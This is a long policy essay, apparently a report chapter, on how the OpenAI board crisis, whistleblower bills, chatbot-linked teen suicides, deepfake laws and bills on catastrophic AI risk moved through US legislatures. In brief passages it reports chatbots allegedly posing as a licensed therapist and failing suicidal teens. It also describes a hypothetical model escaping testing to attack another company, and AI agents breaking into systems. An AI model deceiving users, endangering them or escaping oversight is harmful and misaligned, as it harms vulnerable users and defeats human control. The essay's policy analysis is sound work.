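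The staff came closest to being concentrated victims, because they shared an employer and were preparing to sell shares to investors that month. The sale was reportedly worth about $1 billion, or more than $1 million per employee on average, although some held far more than others. If most of the staff had left for Microsoft, the shares might have become nearly worthless.

Olson's theory predicts that such people will organise, and they did so over a weekend. But their aim was to bring Altman back, which protected the sale, whereas a new law would have done nothing for them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers like these, who have a large share in the company's future profits and whom the company can't easily replace. The chapter argues that OpenAI had shielded its board from shareholders who might put profit first, and so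 left it exposed to superstakeholders who also wanted to put profit first.

Enron's employees had already lost their jobs and savings when they went to Washington, and no rival company had offered to hire them all. The loss that OpenAI's employees faced never happened. By the spring of 2026 the company's valuation had reached $852 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. That is about ten times the valuation in the 2023 share sale, though part of the increase is money that investors have added since. Microsoft's shareholders were barely affected by the crisis. Its share price fell by less than 2% on the Friday and closed at a record high on the Monday.

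The removed directors lost influence and, for a while, some reputation. The outside directors held no shares in OpenAI, so they had no money at stake in the company. If Altman's return made a dangerous release more likely, everyone became slightly less safe, but nobody could say by how much or name a person it had hurt.

A different ending might have left people with real losses without helping the case for regulation. If the directors had held out and the staff had left, hundreds of people would have lost paper fortunes and blamed a board that worried about safety. They might well have wanted a law to stop nonprofit boards from doing the same again. Arthur Andersen's staff were in a similar position in 2002, when they rallied against the prosecutors rather than against lax auditing.

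### What officials did

No congressional committee appears to have held a hearing on the firing, and no known federal bill named it. Regulators did respond, but under laws that protect investors and competition. The SEC opened an inquiry into whether OpenAI had misled its investors, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024, but no charges are known to have followed. Britain's competition authority asked in December 2023 whether Microsoft's part in the crisis showed that it had gained control of OpenAI, and decided in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. The European Commission considered a similar question and dropped it. The US Federal Trade Commission included OpenAI and Microsoft in a wider study of large AI investments.

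Each of these bodies had to ask whether someone with a recognised financial interest had been harmed. The job of asking whether OpenAI was still pursuing its mission belonged instead to the attorneys general of two states, who became important only when the company tried to change its structure.

In September 2024, ten months after the firing, Toner testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee along with a former OpenAI researcher and two other people who had worked for technology companies. The hearing dealt with what insiders knew about AI's risks in general.

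### Self-governance or a quarrel at work?

In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI, it was OpenAI, which had been founded for that purpose and had given its board power over the investors. The board used that power and lost, and they concluded that no company's internal arrangements would withstand the profit motive and that governments should start building effective rules at once. They also wanted lawmakers to write those rules independently of the leading companies, since badly designed rules could burden small firms and protect large ones from competition.

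Lostri and colleagues had reached much the same view within a week of Altman's return, by comparing AI with cybersecurity. For decades American governments relied on voluntary standards, while companies sold insecure software because delaying a product to secure it was unprofitable. Lostri and colleagues expect AI companies to behave the same way. They claim only that the companies will not restrain themselves, and do not say what the rules should contain or whether regulation is wise on balance.

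One failed dismissal is weak support for such a general conclusion, because this board made its own defeat more likely by giving the staff almost no explanation and publishing none of its evidence. If the board had explained itself, it might have kept more of the staff on its side, although employees with a million dollars at stake would have been hard to persuade.

The crisis can also be read as an employment dispute that was no concern of the legislature. Emmett Shear, interim chief executive for about two days, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed some 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that a breakdown of trust had caused the firing, and did not find that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had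 led to it. The new board's leaders cited this review when they answered Toner and McCauley in *The Economist*. But OpenAI had commissioned the review and never published it in full, so outsiders can't check the summary.

Early commentary sometimes overstated the safety dispute. Lostri and colleagues mention a letter from researchers about an algorithmic breakthrough called Q* as a possible trigger, but neither Toner nor McCauley has given it as the reason. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate accounts of the company's safety procedures.

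If she is right, the two readings are closer than they seem, because a board that cannot believe what its chief executive tells it about safety cannot supervise safety, even when no particular product is in dispute. Sarbanes–Oxley dealt with the same problem in company accounts by making chief executives certify them. But Enron's false statements caused losses that shareholders could calculate from the fall in their shares, while nobody has identified a loss that followed from anything Altman told his board.

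### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million by refusing. Altman apologised within a day of the story, and the company soon released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take anyone's shares.

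The crisis now had identifiable complainants with a grievance that was easy to understand. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Ordinary whistleblower law did little for them because it mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, and the dangers that worried them didn't involve any. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator with a long interest in whistleblowers, received a copy of the complaint and wrote to Altman about it on 1 August.

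Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and MeriTalk reported plans for a matching bipartisan House bill. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explicitly justifies the bill by citing the chilling effect of AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Workers whose employers retaliated could get their jobs back and, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains, receive double their lost pay.

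Sayidali and colleagues use the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to illustrate the gap in current law. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model under test might escape and attack another company, and had warned the government, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. Federal employees have had such protection for decades. Retaliation is also difficult to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says her objection played no part in the dismissal and gives another reason, which she denies.

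The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee and stayed there. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. This had no visible effect. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to get the Act through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the Act as still pending on 5 November.

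The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June 2026, also included whistleblower protections. Its sponsors divided it into smaller bills, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The defence bill was still under negotiation at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the amendment could still succeed. If it fails, Grassley's bill will lapse with the old Congress in January, and its supporters will have to start again in a Senate with a Democratic majority.

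California acted sooner, with a frontier-safety law in September 2025. The law began that year as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing and gained its better-known disclosure duties later. It protects only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report breaches of the law or dangers that reach a "catastrophic" threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had lost confidence in the company more generally, as Kokotajlo had, might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the protection's narrow scope to late amendments.

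In 2002 Grassley and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, wrote the protection for corporate whistleblowers that became part of Sarbanes–Oxley. It became law within months because it was included in a larger bill that few members dared to oppose. Grassley's AI whistleblower bill applies much the same idea and also has support from both parties. It has had named complainants, a finished text and eighteen months, but there has been no comparable larger bill to include it in. Kokotajlo and his colleagues were enough to get the bill written. They may also have had less effect than Enron's retirees because OpenAI gave way so quickly. By the time Grassley introduced the bill, the company had withdrawn the threat to their shares, and the remaining concern was for future employees.

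### Beneficiaries who cannot sue

OpenAI's restructuring made the question of who was harmed a legal one. In December 2024 the company announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares but give up control. Because the nonprofit held its rights for the benefit of humanity, humanity would bear the loss if the nonprofit gave up too much or accepted too little in return.

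A court will normally hear a claim only from someone whose own legal interests are at stake, a requirement known as standing. Shareholders can sue a company's directors, and the named beneficiaries of a family trust can sue its trustees. A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous and vaguely defined to have standing, and if any member of the public could sue, charities would spend donations on lawyers. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Most of the directors who had been ready to confront Altman had left OpenAI's board.

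The same difficulty arises at Anthropic, where a trust with a duty to humanity elects some of the directors. Its lawyers say that the company and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust. According to the chapter, shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company but would be unlikely to sue them for allowing something unsafe and profitable.

Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, therefore acted for its beneficiaries. Charities, former employees and well-known researchers wrote to them to oppose the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. That September the two officials wrote to the company again, this time about the deaths of chatbot users, and said its safeguards had not worked. Victims of the company's product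 thus became part of the dispute over its structure, although Jennings and Bonta had begun their review well before those deaths became public.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, when both attorneys general agreed, on conditions, not to oppose it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the new corporation's directors. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

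These commitments are legally binding, and in some respects they go further than anything Congress has passed on frontier AI. But they bind only one company and depend on future attorneys general to enforce them. Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the Foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members, so the Foundation would be supervising itself. The agreement only partly addressed this objection, by requiring at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board.

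The financial side is harder to judge. The Foundation received about 26% of the new corporation, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the share price rises very steeply. In exchange, it gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps, which might have been worth nothing or, if AI transforms the economy, far more than $130 billion. Divided among the world's eight billion people, the Foundation's stake comes to about $16 each, too little for anyone to sue over an error in the amount, even if the law allowed it.

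In early 2025 Diane Papan, a member of the California Assembly, proposed a bill to block conversions like OpenAI's. That spring she replaced its text with provisions about aircraft liens. The nonprofit's beneficiaries had no organisation that could punish a legislator politically for dropping the subject, but the attorneys general could continue their reviews of the conversion without a new law.

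### Musk's lawsuit

The closest thing to a private plaintiff was Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had given it $38 million before he left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves at the charity's expense. He had a financial stake and a grievance, but he also owned a rival AI company, xAI, and had himself proposed taking control of OpenAI in early 2018, as International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) recounts. Bonta's office declined to join his lawsuit, saying it did not see how it served the public.

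Musk asked for Altman's removal, the reversal of the restructuring, and damages. Free Press Journal puts the damages at $150 billion, while The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) puts them at up to $134 billion. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a jury in Oakland unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, immediately adopted it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft. The jury considered only whether Musk had sued in time, not whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

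The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The first claim was timely only if the harm occurred after August 2021, but OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019. Such limits hinder people with a small or uncertain stake, who have little reason to watch a charity closely and may understand a gradual change only when it is nearly complete. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring claims of this kind, which makes the public even more dependent on that office.

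### Other reasons for the missing statute

The firing of Altman seems to fit the argument from Enron well, because it lacked concentrated victims. But it also lacked most of the other conditions that helped Sarbanes–Oxley pass, so the case cannot show which of these conditions mattered.

In the winter after Enron collapsed, Congress had proposals about auditors that Arthur Levitt and others had been refining for years. In November 2023 it had some outlines for licensing AI models but no developed plan for the boards of AI companies, whose regulation it mostly leaves to the states. Enron's bankruptcy also made its documents public, while OpenAI's former directors waited six months to publish their case and could not release the evidence behind it. People also didn't agree on who was to blame. Altman was popular with his staff and had asked senators in May 2023 to regulate his industry, so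 he would have been an unlikely villain at a hearing. The crisis was over in five days, before most members of Congress could have formed an opinion of it.

Victims could plausibly have supplied several of these missing pieces. Ruined employees would have sued, their lawsuits would have forced the release of documents, and the documents might have identified a culprit. But the bribery scandal of the 1970s didn't need victims' lawsuits to bring out documents, because the SEC could demand them itself. The lack of an agency with that power over AI developers explains Congress's inaction about as well as the lack of victims does.

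The whistleblower bill is the more informative result because it had named complainants and a ready text, yet did not pass in its first eighteen months. This suggests that identifiable people with a grievance are not enough, at least when their losses are few and quickly reversed. Events at OpenAI support a modest version of the claim, that a struggle for control of an AI company is unlikely to produce a federal statute when nobody outside the company can show a loss. They offer much less support for the idea that a lack of victims was what prevented one. The conditions that Jennings and Bonta obtained are evidence that officials with existing powers can protect a public that is not organised and cannot prove an injury.

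## Chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes: AI laws with named victims

Some people harmed by AI products have lobbied for new laws in person. They include teenagers whose classmates used AI to make fake nude pictures of them, and parents whose children died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These harms happened one at a time, so the victims are more identifiable than concentrated, but lawyers and advocacy groups soon brought many of them together. Congress has passed one of the laws they asked for, and several states have passed others.

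### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023 a boy in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old classmate, and several of her friends into nude pictures, which he spread on Snapchat. That month Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that boys at her school in Westfield, New Jersey, had made similar pictures of girls there. Both teenagers began to campaign with their mothers. Berry's mother spent months asking Snapchat to remove the pictures, which it did only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

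Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it without objection that December, but it failed when a large spending bill that included it collapsed for unrelated reasons. The Senate passed it again in February 2025. First Lady Melania Trump met Berry and Mani at the Capitol in March and urged the House to act. The House passed the bill 409 to 2 in April, and Donald Trump signed it on 19 May.

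The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Offenders can get up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Websites and apps that host users' content must remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which has applied since May 2026.

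Berry and Mani were effective advocates, but the bill had other advantages. Meta, Snap and TikTok supported it. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing real intimate pictures without consent, and large platforms already removed material in response to copyright claims. Objections to the 48-hour rule changed hardly any votes. Civil liberties groups warned that people would abuse it to get lawful material taken down, and even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to criminalize sharing intimate pictures without consent, objected to it.

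The Act also places duties only on people who publish the pictures and platforms that carry them, not on people who build AI, such as the maker of the app that produced Berry's pictures. Later measures also address how the pictures are made. In January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act without objection. It would let victims sue those who make or share such fakes, but it is not known to have become law. Britain's ban on creating them took effect in February 2026, and the government announced plans to outlaw tools designed to make them.

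### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had hired the startup's founders and licensed its technology. According to Fox News, she told senators that the chatbot had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist and had not directed her son to help.

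In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. The companies settled with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in August. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) summarises the dispute. The family alleges that OpenAI's own system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, some with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and replies that ChatGPT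 directed him to crisis resources over 100 times. The family alleges in its complaint that he could easily get past those messages. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the lawsuit.

Suicide rarely has a single cause, and these allegations come from one side of a lawsuit. But they give legislators a documented account of what a company's system detected and what the company did about it, which the OpenAI board crisis never produced. Nhando describes similar complaints from the families of Juliana Peralta, 13, and Amaurie Lacey, 17. Florida sued OpenAI in 2026 over claims that included a gunman's use of ChatGPT before a university shooting, and eight more states sued the company that October under consumer protection laws.

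Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, introduced a bill six weeks later with bereaved parents beside him. Fox News reports that he has defended the families against what he considers unfair blame, saying they are "all engaged parents." His defense suggests that a child's death does not automatically turn people against the company.

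### Laws in California and New York

California's SB 243 was the best-known early state law on these chatbots. State senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, and Garcia campaigned for it. The Assembly passed it 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) lists its main duties, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI, detect users who show signs of suicidal thoughts and refer them to help, and filter sexually explicit material for minors. People injured by a violation can sue.

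Several child-safety groups had withdrawn their support because late amendments weakened the bill. They preferred a stricter one, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. Newsom vetoed that bill the same day, saying it might stop minors from using AI tools at all. The families got a stronger law in September 2026, a year after the first, when Newsom signed a bill that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they have tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

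New York also started with disclosure. A 2025 law requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not human, and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader law on 28 October 2026, in the last week of her re-election campaign. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) points out that although the law refers to companions, it covers most conversational AI, including tools not marketed as companions.

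From 1 January 2027, a chatbot in New York may not tell a minor that it is human or has feelings, flatter the minor, encourage secrecy or self-harm, or bring up personal matters from an earlier session. Operators must use some method to check users' ages. The Indian Express reports penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and notes that the law does not define flattery. A policy analyst quoted in the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A court may have to decide that before the law protects many children.

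Results in other states are mixed. Washington State passed protections like California's, and Nebraska's legislature unanimously passed chatbot rules in April 2026 in a bill that also dealt with farm data. In Kansas, a child-safety bill about app stores passed the state senate and won a House committee's support, but HPPR's *After failing to pass online protections for minors, Kansas lawmakers appear eager* (2026) reports that the full House declined to take it up. A series of technology lobbyists had spoken to House members at the bill's hearing.

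### The GUARD Act's unanimous committee

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar minors from AI companions, chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or therapy. Every user of an AI chatbot would need an account, and existing accounts would be frozen until their owners proved their age. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* adds that a typed birth date would not count as proof, and that chatbots would have to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. Companies could face criminal fines of up to $100,000 per offence if their chatbots engaged in sexual content with minors or encouraged them towards violence, according to K-12 Dive.

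The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. Parents of the victims watched the vote, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 cosponsors, from Tom Cotton and Mike Lee on the right to Peter Welch and Sheldon Whitehouse on the left. Hawley told Fox News that the committee had resisted a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry".

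Seven months later the full Senate is not known to have voted on it. Two larger packages have also stalled.

The House passed one of them, the KIDS Act, on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. It combines a dozen bills on children's online safety, and its chatbot provisions are mild. Chatbots would have to disclose that they are AI, and parents would get new controls, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). House leaders used a fast procedure that requires two thirds of the votes, and the bill got only eleven more than it needed.

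The Senate's alternative is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which is mainly about social media. It would place a "duty of care" on platforms, legally requiring them to take reasonable care that their design does not cause certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders or compulsive use. Senators first introduced it in 2022, and parents who blame social media for their children's deaths have lobbied for it since. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never took up that version, so the bill had to start again.

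| Measure | Best vote | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | House 409–2, Senate without objection | In force |
| California's SB 243 | Assembly 59–1 | In force |
| New York's minors' chatbot law | Signed 28 October 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| GUARD Act | Senate committee 22–0 | No known vote in the full Senate |
| KIDS Act | House 267–117 | Awaiting the Senate |
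| KOSA | Senate 91–3 in 2024; committee voice vote in August 2026 | No floor vote in this Congress |

### What held it up

No Senate leader appears to have publicly explained why the GUARD Act has not had a vote, but the treatment of similar bills suggests several reasons.

One is procedure, because without unanimous consent the majority leader, John Thune, has to give a bill several days of floor time. Hawley asked Thune for a vote as soon as the committee had finished. When Blumenthal sought unanimous consent for KOSA on 30 September, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports his argument that the duty of care would push platforms to restrict constitutionally protected speech. The GUARD Act's rule that adults must prove their age before they use a chatbot is open to a similar objection.

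Both industry and civil-liberties groups oppose mandatory age checks. NetChoice, a technology industry group, called the GUARD Act an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism" and warned, in a statement quoted by Roll Call, that companies would have to store identity documents that criminals would try to steal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often opposes the same companies, also objected on privacy and free-speech grounds. The industry had accepted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which required platforms to delete pictures that few of them wanted. The GUARD Act would make every customer go through an identity check, and companies would lose some of their youngest customers. The victims were equally sympathetic, so the cost to companies better explains why the TAKE IT DOWN Act moved faster.

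Rival bills may have slowed the GUARD Act as much as its opponents did. Two days before the committee's vote, Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act. CNA reports that under it, companies would offer family accounts that let parents read their children's chats and set time limits. John Curtis and Adam Schiff, who had joined that bill, unveiled another in June, and News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes another from July. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which approved four child-safety bills on 5 August, some of them on chatbots. A senator who wants to be seen acting on the deaths can now choose among several bills, and Thune can reasonably say that the sponsors should first agree on one.

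The House has its own version of the GUARD Act, but its sponsor was still asking for a committee vote in June. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers had not agreed on the competing packages.

Some of the delay comes from the families' own allies. Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, urged the House to reject the KIDS Act because it lacks a duty of care, and 85 Democrats voted against it. Forty-four attorneys general feared that the KIDS Act would restrict stronger state enforcement, and 45 then endorsed the Senate's KOSA in November. Blumenthal has little reason to compromise now, since his party takes over both chambers in January. In *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026), he told Connecticut Public that supporters might be in a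 better position then. But KOSA will have to start again without its main Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, who is leaving to become governor of Tennessee.

Congress might still add some of this to the annual defence bill in December. Even so, the GUARD Act shows that grieving families and a unanimous committee are not enough to get a federal law within a year. KOSA shows the same over a longer period and with more votes. The families won a hearing, a text and a recorded vote, which was everything the committee's members alone could give them. They could not make Thune schedule a debate or make the House agree.

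### Compared with bills on catastrophic risk

Bills with and without victims can rarely be compared, but Hawley and Blumenthal sponsor one of each. A month before the GUARD Act, they introduced a bill to have the federal government evaluate advanced AI systems for serious dangers. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September 2026 that they were still writing to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on it, and no committee is known to have approved it. The two bills had the same sponsors in the same Congress, but only the one with bereaved parents is known to have got through a committee.

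That is decent evidence that victims help a bill in its early stages. It is weaker evidence of how much they help, because the bills also differ in what they would require. The Judiciary Committee, on which both sponsors sit, could understand an age limit immediately. A programme to test unreleased models raises questions about methods, secrecy and staff that a few weeks of hearings would not settle.

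The advantage of having named victims disappeared on the Senate floor. Paul blocked KOSA, which bereaved parents had supported for years, with the same manoeuvre he had used two weeks earlier against a bill whose victims were entirely hypothetical. That bill, by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's view that Congress should understand the technology better first.

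At the state level, too, a law with named victims moved no faster than one without them. California legislators introduced both SB 243, the chatbot law, and the state's frontier-safety law, which followed no disaster, in January 2025. Newsom signed the frontier-safety law two weeks before SB 243, although SB 243 had the wider margin in the state senate, 33–3 against 29–8.

Child protection had support from both parties long before companion chatbots became known. Congress passed a children's online privacy law in 1998, and most senators had voted for KOSA before they first considered the GUARD Act. Tech Oversight Project (2026), one of the groups that applauded the committee's vote, and Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, had also spent years lobbying against social media companies, so they knew which staff to call and how to prepare a parent for a hearing. The remedies were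 simple too, since a legislator can explain in a sentence why a chatbot should say that it is a machine or give a suicidal teenager a helpline number.

Cases involving adults help separate the effect of a named victim from the effect of a child victim. Chatbots have allegedly contributed to the deaths and psychotic episodes of adults too, and those families have also been publicly named and filed lawsuits. The suicide protocols in California and New York cover users of any age, but the strictest bans protect only minors. Legislators seem to have responded to victims being children at least as much as to their being identifiable, which fits the weak results of the experiments on identifiable victims.

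### Do these laws reach beyond the product?

As written, nearly all of these measures regulate the product that did the harm. The GUARD Act has rules on age, disclosure and content, but it would not require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect an employee who reported a danger, or change who sits on its board. New York's law is stricter about design but no broader in purpose. A company could comply with both and still release a model that helped someone attack a power grid.

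California's audit law of September 2026 is the clearest exception. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped that everyday harms would lead to independent audits, and in California they did. The audits will cover risks to children rather than risks to civilisation. But the state has accepted the principle of outside inspection, which developers resist elsewhere, and firms that gain experience from these audits could later be hired to audit other risks.

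People who think that victims widen support for general AI law can also point to a September 2026 hearing hosted by Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative, as co-chair of the Monopoly Busters Caucus, a group concerned with corporate power. According to News India Times, the witnesses included Leila Turner-Scott, whose son died after following what ChatGPT had presented as safety guidance. The hearing also heard from a whistleblower who had worked at Meta, a co-director of the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of large technology companies, and a co-founder of a climate group for Amazon employees. Jayapal connected their complaints with AI researchers' warnings about extinction and said she would soon propose a national charter for AI companies, similar to the one for banks.

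A charter would be corporate governance law, because a government that grants a charter can set conditions on how the company is run and can revoke the charter. Turner-Scott's presence probably made the argument harder to dismiss as theoretical. Her son was 19, so a law for minors would not have helped him, and his case supports a general duty better than Setzer's or Raine's does.

However, the hearing is weak evidence. A caucus cannot subpoena witnesses or approve a bill, Jayapal's party was in the minority, and she had announced a charter but not published it. Jayapal was already a critic of large technology companies, so the testimony may have strengthened a campaign against their power without attracting new supporters.

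The attorneys general of California and Delaware came closer to using the deaths to change how AI is governed when they raised them with OpenAI during its restructuring. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Blackburn led the effort after abandoning a compromise with Cruz, largely because she feared the freeze would block states from protecting children. Concern for children thus protected state AI laws of every kind, including those on catastrophic risk, without anyone having to agree about superintelligence.

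The opposing view is that victims narrow the debate to their own case, and Hawley has provided some of the best evidence for it. When he argued for the GUARD Act, he told Fox News that "this isn't theoretical" and that it wasn't about "an esoteric problem", which presents the suicides as a more serious subject than the predictions. In September 2026 he moved on to AI agents that hack into other systems. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wants companies to pay for damage caused by agents they designed recklessly, and would rather discuss that than "all of this talk about the end of the world".

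Yet Hawley's proposal shows that the narrowing is not complete. His examples were an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency department or shuts down a bank, which are close to the disasters Stuart Russell described. Hawley had started with a product that hurt children, but his rule would cover any product that could hurt people, though it would still apply only after the damage was done.

So far, legislators who began with bills to protect children have often gone on to other AI bills, but the laws they have passed mostly cover only chatbots and their users. The timing makes it hard to tell why they took up the other bills. The deaths cannot simply have led Blumenthal and Hawley from the GUARD Act to their evaluation bill, because they introduced the evaluation bill first. The agent break-ins also gave everyone a separate reason to worry in 2026.

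A narrow law can also hinder a general one. The Trump administration has opposed most state regulation of AI but has endorsed protections for children, and its December 2025 order on state AI laws told officials to exempt child-safety laws from the preemption they would propose to Congress. This lets a president support the families while trying to preempt state laws on frontier AI. PYMNTS reports that the House left preemption of state AI laws out of the KIDS Act, and that senators were expected to reopen the question. If senators add preemption to the bill, members who want to support the bereaved parents would also have to vote to override state AI laws.

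## Laws on catastrophic AI risk passed before any disaster

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws to prevent an AI catastrophe, although none has happened yet. Nobody could testify about one the way bereaved parents testified about chatbots. These laws are the best evidence against the claim that legislators need victims before they will act. They are weaker evidence that governments will impose heavy duties without victims, because California's governor vetoed the strictest of the American bills.

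### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces its text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

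Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. It would not have been allowed to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Every year, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, and the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed a statement of compliance. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have approved the rules for audits and updated the definition of a covered model.

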